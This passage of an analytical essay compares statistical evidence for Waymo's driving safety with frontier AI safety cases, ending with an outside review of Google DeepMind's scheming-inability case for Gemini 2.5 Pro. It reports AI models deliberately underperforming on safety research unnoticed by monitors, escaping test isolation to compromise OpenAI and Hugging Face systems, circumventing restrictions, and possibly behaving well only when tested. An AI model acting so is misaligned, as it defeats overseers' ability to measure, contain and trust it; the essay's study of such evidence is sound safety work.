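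Deaths are much closer to the limit of what Waymo's mileage can show statistically. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is double RAND's, partly because it counts every driver in a crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and the comparison depends on how many Waymo has had.

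| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed to show it is no worse than human drivers (95% confidence) | Are 271 million enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 136 million | Yes |
| 1 | 215 million | Yes |
| 2 | 286 million | No |
| 3 | 352 million | No |

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately from those with serious injuries. It reports three crashes in the combined category, so at most three should have been fatal, unless some police reports are missing. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths. Even if none were fatal, the record would show only that its fatal crash rate is at most half the human rate. RAND's stricter benchmark requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than the fleet has driven.

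Claims about deaths therefore still depend on inference rather than direct measurement. If serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal as when people drive, the 95% reduction in them implies a similar reduction in deaths. Waymo also cites a study that simulated its software in real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the drivers who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other drivers. Both arguments suggest that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and both are much better supported than they could have been in 2020.

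### New software and new cities

All these totals combine miles driven by many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises the familiar objection about updates in an article by Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Restarting the count of miles with every software release would be less of a problem for common crashes, because the fleet is so large. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, it would need roughly a week to show that a new version had fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, and about four weeks to show that it caused fewer serious injuries. Showing that it caused fewer deaths would take about eight months, and engineers would probably have changed the software again by then.

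The reduction in injury crashes has also been steady. It was 80% after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and 82% after 271 million, so updates don't seem to have made the cars worse on average.

An average can hide a particular fault, however, especially one that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The school-bus failures were one example, and the cars' trouble with roadworks is another. In May 2026, after cars had driven into construction zones on freeways, Waymo suspended its freeway rides and made changes. It began restoring the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", and the company paused freeway rides in every market. According to Sataua, Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no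 collisions or injuries. They would not have appeared in its crash rates even if those rates covered freeways.

Early results from new cities can also rest on too few crashes to be conclusive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', but that figure came from only two crashes. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 21 million miles there. In Atlanta, its cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, when human drivers would have had about two. This is weak evidence because a fleet no safer than people would have a 15% chance of doing as well. The evidence on airbag crashes is already convincing, since Waymo's cars had about two when human drivers would have had 24. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the record doesn't cover snowy roads.

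### Aurora's trucks

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, relied on its safety case with much less driverless experience. It began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after completing a safety case whose top-level claim was that its vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. When it announced the launch, its trucks had driven about 3 million miles under supervision and just over 1,200 without a driver. Within weeks, at the truck manufacturer's request, it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer, though it said the system didn't need one.

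Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, but outsiders can't judge the argument without the supporting evidence, and the company's early operating record is too short to replace it. By early 2026 Aurora was reporting about 250,000 driverless miles without a collision that it attributed to its system. By the rule of three, that excludes only rates above one such collision in 83,000 miles. The count also leaves out collisions that Aurora blamed on others, whereas Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Because a loaded lorry can do far more damage than a car, fatal crashes matter most, and Aurora would need hundreds of times as many miles without a death to show that its rate of them is low.

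### What regulators ask for

Regulators have mostly moved towards asking for a safety argument before release and data afterwards. Under the UN regulation on automated driving systems, whose text a UN working party approved in January 2026, a manufacturer must present a safety case and show that it manages safety properly. Authorities can check its claims with tests. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety problems.

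Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also covers both stages. It calls for safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and it requires the government to monitor how the vehicles perform. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The British standard is higher than that of the average driver and harder to test, because regulators can count crashes per mile for all drivers but have no separate mileage for careful and competent ones. Even after a fleet has driven a long way, they will have to rely partly on argument to decide whether it meets the standard.

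US federal rules don't require companies to produce a safety case. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case, and the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill drafted in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would make safety cases compulsory. Federal rules do require companies to report crashes but, as IIHS points out, not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't. Requiring companies to report mileage would take little effort and would be a useful addition to any of these rules.

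California's freeway ban shows how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. Regulators imposed the ban because of what the cars had done in service, and Waymo must show them that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles before they lift it.

### How well the arguments predicted the results

Waymo's main claim in 2020 was that no unreasonable risk remained, but it published no figure for that claim that could be checked against later results. Its early airbag data did give a rate, which proved too high. The eight real and simulated events came to 1.3 per million miles, but the rate over 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix has been 0.30. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the early rate runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. The software has improved and the service area has changed since 2019, and the simulations may also have assumed too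 many collisions.

The early data did better at predicting which crashes the cars would avoid. Schwall and colleagues found no case, real or simulated, of a car leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over. Since then, Waymo has had no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 54. The early data predicted performance at intersections poorly. Five of the eight airbag-level events involved vehicles turning or crossing in front of the Waymo, but Waymo now has 95% fewer airbag crashes at intersections than human drivers, its largest reduction in any kind of crash between vehicles.

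Waymo's good result is only weak evidence about safety arguments in general. Cruise also judged its robotaxis ready for the public, but stopped driverless operation after one dragged a pedestrian. If Waymo counts as a success and Cruise as a failure, the rule of succession gives the next company a 50% chance of success. Waymo's five areas count as one success because the same company developed the software for all of them. The companies that publish enough data to be judged may also be the ones with the best results.

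Waymo's success doesn't refute the exposure view. Supporters of that view said that nobody could know the rate of rare harms before release, and they never predicted that the cars would be dangerous. Waymo still can't measure its rate of fatal crashes.

The record fits staged release best. Waymo drove so few driverless miles at first that a fatal crash was unlikely even if its safety argument was badly wrong. Teoh and colleagues give its driverless mileage in Phoenix as 74,000 in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Over 74,000 miles, cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in 600 chance of being in a fatal crash. If the cars had been ten times as dangerous, the chance would still have been under 2%.

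## How frontier AI safety cases argue, and what their numbers rest on

Unlike Waymo, which began with very few driverless miles, an AI company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, so more depends on whether its safety argument is right.

### Why AI companies took up safety cases

AI companies began with safety frameworks. A framework is a company-wide policy that lists dangerous capabilities, a threshold for each, and the precautions the company will take when a model crosses one. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish a framework and four had done so.

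A company can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model if it set the thresholds in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the safety case to show that a model is below the thresholds and to explain why that makes it safe enough. They also value safety cases for their flexibility. Nobody can write detailed rules for models that don't exist yet, but a regulator can demand a convincing argument and let the developer choose the methods.

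Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their frameworks. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers have no equivalent of the aviation guidelines. Each developer therefore has to decide for itself how much checking is enough.

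### Three kinds of argument

The simplest argument, called an inability argument, is that the model lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, experts first agree on "red lines", skill levels below which a model couldn't help cause a catastrophe. The developer tests whether the model crosses them, and outsiders try to draw out more capability than the developer could. Because users find ways to improve a model after release, the sketch includes a margin for a year of such improvements. Once the improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

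A claim that a model cannot do something at all is like a claim that software has no faults. If it is true, it stays true however many people use the model. Tests support a weaker claim. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a step that an attack requires, then by the rule of three its success rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence. But at a rate of 1%, a user who can recognise a right answer and tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting one.

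Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research have "saturated", meaning the models score too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement.

The next kind, which Barrett and colleagues call a control argument, is that the model could cause harm but safeguards would prevent it. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The evidence comes mostly from testers who attack the safeguards, and the number it supports is the share of attacks that get through.

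The developer can turn that share into a probability of catastrophe in the same way as with the pedestrian behind the parked car. Suppose, with invented figures, that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, and that one in 1,000 of those who get it goes on to cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

1,000 × f × 1/1,000 = f

where f is the share of attempts that get through. If 3,000 test attacks all fail, f is below one in 1,000, and so is the yearly probability of catastrophe. That is still 10,000 times the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use as their example of a target.

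The pedestrian calculation drew on driving logs and crash records, but here the number of attempts and the share that end in catastrophe are guesses. Attackers also learn, and if one finds a request that works, others can copy it, and f may jump from nearly zero to nearly one overnight. The safeguards have to be running, too, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and raised its rating of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result.

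The remaining option is a trustworthiness argument, in which developers argue that the model could cause the harm but won't. They can support this with the model's behaviour in tests that tempt it to misbehave, its training records, and studies of its internal workings. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, that reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developers didn't intend) from over 10% to under 1%. These rates come from tests designed to provoke scheming, so they are weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use, which could be far lower.

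| Argument | Main evidence | Number it could support | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Tests of dangerous skills, forecasts of improvement | Highest plausible success rate on the tested tasks | Better tools, or a model that underperforms in tests |
| Safeguards would stop the harm | Attacks by testers, monitoring records | Share of attacks that get through | Attackers who learn and share methods |
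| The model can be trusted | Behaviour in tests, training records, studies of its internal workings | Rate of misbehaviour in tests | A model that behaves differently when tested |

### The statistical burden in tasks

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without deleting a file it should have kept. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. If people give the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures a day.

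A developer can run many more tests than that. The table is based on 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel, each taking ten minutes per task.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures at 10 million tasks a day | Clean tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 a day | 3,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 a day | 300,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 a day | 30 million | 3 weeks |
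| 1 in 37 quadrillion | 1 in 10 million years | 110 quadrillion | 200 million years |

The first three rows show an advantage over cars. RAND's hundred cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, while an AI company can run as many copies of its model as its computers allow and repeat the tests for each new version. The amount of testing needed for ordinary failures is therefore manageable, if the test tasks resemble what users ask for and a computer can reliably spot the failures.

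The advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. Some of OpenAI's models now work unattended for days or weeks. If each task took a week, the 30 million tests in the third row would take 58 years.

The last row is the yearly target from Buhl and colleagues, converted into a rate per task. No amount of computing will make it feasible to test for that rate, so a developer who claims it has to derive it from an argument.

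Carmakers could also base their target on the accident rate of human drivers. Nobody has a comparable rate for catastrophes caused by general-purpose AI, so a developer has to choose a target without such a baseline and defend it.

Operating experience loses its value faster too. Companies replace their models every few months, and a new model can have skills the old one lacked, which seldom happens with a new braking system. Users also connect a model to new tools and give it jobs that nobody had in mind when the developer chose the test tasks.

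### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model picks its words partly at random, so every prompt has some probability of producing a given bad answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability of an exact piece of text without waiting for the model to write it. They can therefore tell a prompt with a one in a million chance of a bad answer from one with a one in a billion chance, though both would look safe in an ordinary test.

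The forecast comes from the worst prompts in the sample. The worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows, and Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern. If its probability of producing the bad answer is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of a million will produce the bad answer about one time in 60.

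Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted when several kinds of bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is the most promising answer to the statistical burden for AI that I know of, and cars have nothing quite like it. But forecasting 1,000 times beyond 3,000 test prompts covers only 3 million queries, or about seven hours of use at 10 million a day. The forecast also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the model behaves the same way on both.

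### If the model can recognise a test

That last assumption matters most for trustworthiness arguments. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure, before any testing, that a model is trustworthy. If it isn't, she thinks there is an even chance that it would recognise every test and behave well until release. Even if the tests are certain to expose any other untrustworthy model, her confidence after a perfect record can't exceed

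0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 97.4%

Running 3 billion tests instead of 3,000 doesn't change this limit. To reach 99.9%, she would first have to be about 98% sure that the tests would expose an untrustworthy model. More tests of the same kind can't make her surer of that, so she needs other evidence, such as tests that the model can't tell from real work.

A model can also mislead an assessor by doing worse than it could. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when the framing was research into making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

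An inability argument treats a low score as a sign of low ability. Here the framing alone changed the score by more than a third. OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and the tasks didn't test for dangerous skills, so the finding doesn't show that the model hid one. But a developer who relies on a low score now needs evidence that the model was doing its best. One way to get it is to compare scores on the same task under different descriptions, as OpenAI did. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the developer would have to check again with each new model. If a company uses its models to help with safety research, its evidence may also be worse than it looks.

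The other finding came from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

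The incident happened with reduced safeguards, so it can't be used to estimate how often a released model would do the same. It does show that a team of specialists can misjudge what a model will do in a test they designed themselves. Unlike track testing for cars, which is the safe part of the work, evaluating a capable enough AI model can lead to a real failure that harms people who have nothing to do with the test.

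Limited use by a company's own staff can reveal problems that evaluations miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work for long periods, that got round restrictions in ways none of the existing evaluations had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole course of work instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor.

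Staged release worked here as its supporters hoped, because OpenAI found the fault while few people were using the model and suspended access. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so if the fault doesn't reappear, that may mean only that the model happened to do something else. OpenAI also says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say how many tasks the model performed in that time, so outsiders can't work out what failure rate this result rules out.

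### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI doesn't yet claim to have full safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

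OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out layers of protection for each stage of a model's life. The company contains models during research, tests and closely monitors them while staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. This is mainly a control argument. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

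That figure is a response time, not a probability of harm, and an engineer can check it by giving the order to halt and timing the result. To estimate the probability of harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often a model does something that calls for a halt, how often the monitors detect it, and how much damage the model can do before they detect it. The July incident and the monitors' failure to spot underperformance suggest that detection is the weaker part of this safeguard.

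Anthropic rates the overall risk from its models in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it describes the models' capabilities, their behaviour and the precautions taken for each kind of threat, and then gives a level of risk. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

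These ratings are judgements about a body of evidence, not results from a failure count or a formula. Giving a judgement is probably more honest than giving a figure with several decimal places, but it makes the ratings hard to use. One reader may take "low" to mean one in 100 while another takes it to mean one in 100,000, much as officials before the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" meant. Readers also can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low". A regulator would learn more from even a wide range, such as one in 10,000 to one in 100 a year.

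METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) had access to an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its review. It also examined a February 2026 report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism is of the argument, and a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor.

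The review of the same part of the August report was more favourable. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers could therefore accept the company's risk rating and still disagree with it about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date the report covers, which is a long time given how fast the models change.

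Outsiders can't check much of this. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outside reviewers have had varying access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed a report doesn't know whether the reviewers saw the underlying data or just the company's account of it. Google DeepMind has also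 let outsiders examine one of its safety cases.

### Scoring the argument or rebuilding it

Barrett and colleagues tried to put a probability on an AI safety case, using a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template's top-level claim is that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim depends on two others: that the model wouldn't make attackers using conventional methods more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

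Even a fragment of this argument required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could justify that much confidence, especially in judgements about the future, and expected the whole argument to be even harder to justify. They noted that using several independent arguments for the same claim might work better.

The inputs have to come from somebody's judgement, and Barrett and colleagues wanted that judgement to be repeatable. They used language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which several experts estimate a probability separately, read one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. Anyone can inspect the reasoning and run the panel again, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. Language models learn from much the same text, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different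 careers.

Their analogy is a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny, and that she is 95% confident because her past forecasts of sun were right 19 times out of 20. Her confidence rests on a record of forecasts and outcomes, which frontier AI safety cases don't have for catastrophes. Until they do, the panel's figure can help a developer decide which doubt to investigate first, one of the uses Barrett and colleagues propose, but it can't show that the doubt is small.

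They also suggest that a developer might do better to claim that the chance of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage, which is a weaker claim than that a model poses no unacceptable risk. People can have more confidence in the weaker claim, and to make it the developer has to state the risk it is asking others to accept.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, but leave out most of what engineers in those industries do. A typical AI safety case begins when the model is finished, and argues that the model is safe because nobody could find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engine makers also run tests, including bird-strike tests, but they rely mainly on decisions they took throughout the design to make failure unlikely.

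One of their complaints is that the template Barrett and colleagues scored gives evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. If they are right, a figure of 99.3% for this step would measure confidence in reasoning that nobody has written down. Bloomfield and Rushby's check for soundness is meant to prevent this.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers keep a log of hazards from the start and record what they did about each. For the hazard of a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a developer might record that the model learned relevant facts from its training data and that they couldn't all be removed. The next entry might be that training on human feedback made the model refuse most dangerous requests, but not reliably, so the developer added training in reasoning about safety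 rules. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Such a record would make it much harder to forget a hazard, or to leave one open as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod, but it wouldn't provide a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. To decide when to stop adding precautions, they use the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But they admit that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. If it is, no precaution costs too much and a developer following the principle could never stop, so somebody still has to decide what level of risk is low enough.

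Their sample argument also has a familiar gap. It claims that a system won't lead to catastrophe but addresses only two hazards, weapons and deceptive models. They offer these only as examples, but a real case would need a reason to think its list of hazards is complete. They say that borrowing safety cases from other industries depends on the success of safety cases there, but that success is poorly established.

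The events of 2026 do, however, support Feakins and colleagues on timing. The agents in July caused harm during an evaluation, before a safety case for release would normally apply. Two months later, OpenAI called for documentation before training continues, which is a step towards what Feakins and colleagues recommend.

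## A frontier AI safety case under outside review: Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning that outsiders could examine step by step. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. This was an inability argument, in which the company assumed that the model might have bad aims but argued that the model lacked the skill to act on them unnoticed.

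### The argument

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with roughly these steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is "top human-level stealth", meaning that it can act without raising suspicion as well as the most skilled people can. The other is at least "basic situational awareness", meaning that it knows its own circumstances and can use that knowledge.
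2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

The third step follows from the first two. Google DeepMind supported the first step for stealth by comparing the model with employees. Companies supervise their staff, and this has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them. A model under similar supervision would therefore need to be as skilled as those people to succeed at sabotage. For situational awareness, Google DeepMind appealed to expert consensus.

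An argument like this could avoid the problem of the incomplete hazard list. If every way of causing harm by scheming requires the same ability, a developer can show that the model lacks that ability instead of listing the ways. But the developer still has to know that they all require it. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company based this claim on three threats it considered important: sabotage of code, research and decisions.

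### Sixteen tests

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model, describes five challenges for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. In a stealth challenge, the model must reach a goal without raising suspicion. One puts it in a customer support job where it can resolve more requests by breaking the company's rules, but fails if an overseer catches it. The testers compared its scores with those of people who tried the same challenges. In a situational awareness challenge, the model typically can't finish a job until it notices that something about its own set-up is blocking it.

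Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each challenge. Google DeepMind credited it with solving two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges. It failed every attempt at eight of the awareness challenges, and its best score on the other three was 42%. On two stealth challenges it scored about 44% and 35%, similar to the human scores.

By the rule of three, 50 failures in a row show only that the success rate is below about 6%. That would not be very reassuring if the model could keep trying. A low success rate is more reassuring for stealth, because a failed attempt may alert an overseer. But the eight zero scores came from the awareness tests, where a failure need not alert anyone.

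Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below both of the company's thresholds for this risk. A model reaches the lower threshold if, without extra precautions, the company can't rule out that the model's stealth and awareness would let it significantly undermine human control. It reaches the higher threshold if the company still can't rule this out when monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The thresholds are verbal descriptions, so someone has to decide which test scores correspond to them. The reviewers quote Google DeepMind describing its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

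An outside group also tested an early version of the model and found that its scheming ability was similar to other models' and not enough to cause catastrophic harm.

### The doubts Google DeepMind listed

Google DeepMind also published defeaters for its own argument:

- The model might be so good at something else, such as coding, that overseers couldn't understand what it had done.
- It works faster than people and has more opportunities to cause harm, so it might need less stealth than a human saboteur.
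- Companies might supervise AI less closely than staff, because it produces too much to check or because checking costs money.
- The tests might be too hard or too specific, so that a model could fail them and still be able to sabotage real work.
- The model might have done worse than it could, either deliberately or because the testers didn't draw out its full ability.
- The human scores came from very few people and were noisy.

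The company called these doubts important but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate how likely any of them was or explain why the risk was acceptable.

### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review doesn't record any such comments. The reviewers believed the company had deliberately worded its top-level claim broadly, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

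That assumption makes this partly a control argument, because the conclusion then depends on overseers catching the model. Such an argument needs evidence about the overseers, but the reviewers found no description of who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or how often they would miss something.

The reviewers also could not tell what counted as "severe harm". Another Google DeepMind paper had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore defined it themselves as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills 100 to 1,000 people, or injures thousands. The setting was unclear too, because "internal deployment" could mean one research company or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. In the tests, the model had some supporting software, but not necessarily the tools,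 stored information and permissions it would have when deployed.

In other industries, engineers decide how serious a failure would be before deciding how much evidence they need. Carmakers consider how severe the harm could be, how many people are exposed, and whether anyone could control it. Google DeepMind published no such criticality analysis, so the reviewers did their own. They rated the severity as high, the exposure as potentially high, and the controllability as uncertain because the feared behaviour is covert by definition. A car or aircraft system with those ratings would face the strictest requirements.

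This standard may be too strict for what Google DeepMind was trying to do. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. In the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the thresholds for misalignment are "for illustration only" and have no criteria for accepting risk. But in *Gemini 2.5*, the company concluded from the results in all its risk areas, including misalignment, that the model was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm".

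### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The comparison with employees assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that involved no stealth.

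The CrowdStrike incident alone refutes the premise as Google DeepMind wrote it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, so Google DeepMind could reply that its argument is about deliberate, covert sabotage. But that would defend only a narrower claim. The top-level claim in its diagram was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming.

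A long record without sabotage would not be enough to support the premise either. Suppose a company with 185,000 employees went ten years without a severe case of sabotage. By the rule of three, the rate would be below about one in 600,000 per employee per year. But most employees never try to sabotage their employer, so this figure mainly reflects how few people try. Google DeepMind's argument assumes a model that might try, so it depends on how often oversight stops people who do. That rate has to be estimated from the far smaller number of people who try.

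### How much the tests prove

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if Google DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

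One reason is that the tests overlap. In nine of the eleven awareness challenges, the model has to notice much the same kind of obstacle, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. The difference can be large. Suppose an assessor starts with an open mind, and each independent failure doubles the odds that the model lacks awareness. Eleven failures would make her 99.95% confident, but three would make her only 89% confident. (Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't fail all eleven.)

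The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth challenges meaningfully supported the claim. Two others, on which the model scored about as well as people, were weak evidence against it. A model could also fail a challenge for reasons unrelated to stealth, such as poor planning, and then do better with different software around it.

The reviewers didn't turn these judgements into probabilities because the inputs would have been too subjective and the results overlapped. The two who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but that its output was "not directly useful".

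### Missing hazards, bias and confidence

The reviewers' own analysis of how harm could occur included routes that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. An employee might give the model more access than it needs, or staff might rely on it so heavily that they no longer understand their systems. An argument about scheming can reasonably omit these hazards, but the top-level claim is broad enough to include them, and Google DeepMind gave no reason to think that its three threats covered every hazard.

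Google DeepMind showed less bias than one might expect of a company judging its own work. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten as ones the company had already noted, including doubts about the tests and the comparison with human employees. The company also released its tests for others to use. But the ten defeaters that the reviewers added include the most basic objections: whether harm requires situational awareness at all, and whether the top-level claim was broader than the argument for it. Many of the problems were apparent from the reviewers' first reading, once they had pooled their notes, so a few outside readers might have caught them before publication.

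The reviewers had their own leanings. They followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They also used a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create, and some of their criticisms are that the safety case departs from that method's rules. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

The company never stated its confidence as a number. It called the model "almost certainly incapable" in its abstract but wrote "could not" in its diagram. An invented example shows why a number matters. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the necessary awareness. The argument requires only one to be missing, so she can be 96% sure of step 2 if her two doubts are independent. But both judgments rest on the same kind of test, and a model that deliberately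 underperformed could appear to lack both abilities. In the worst case, she can be only 80% sure of step 2. If she is also 75% sure of step 1, the argument gives her between 60% and 72% confidence overall. The chance of severe harm could still be very low, because the model may not be misaligned, but the argument doesn't address that possibility.

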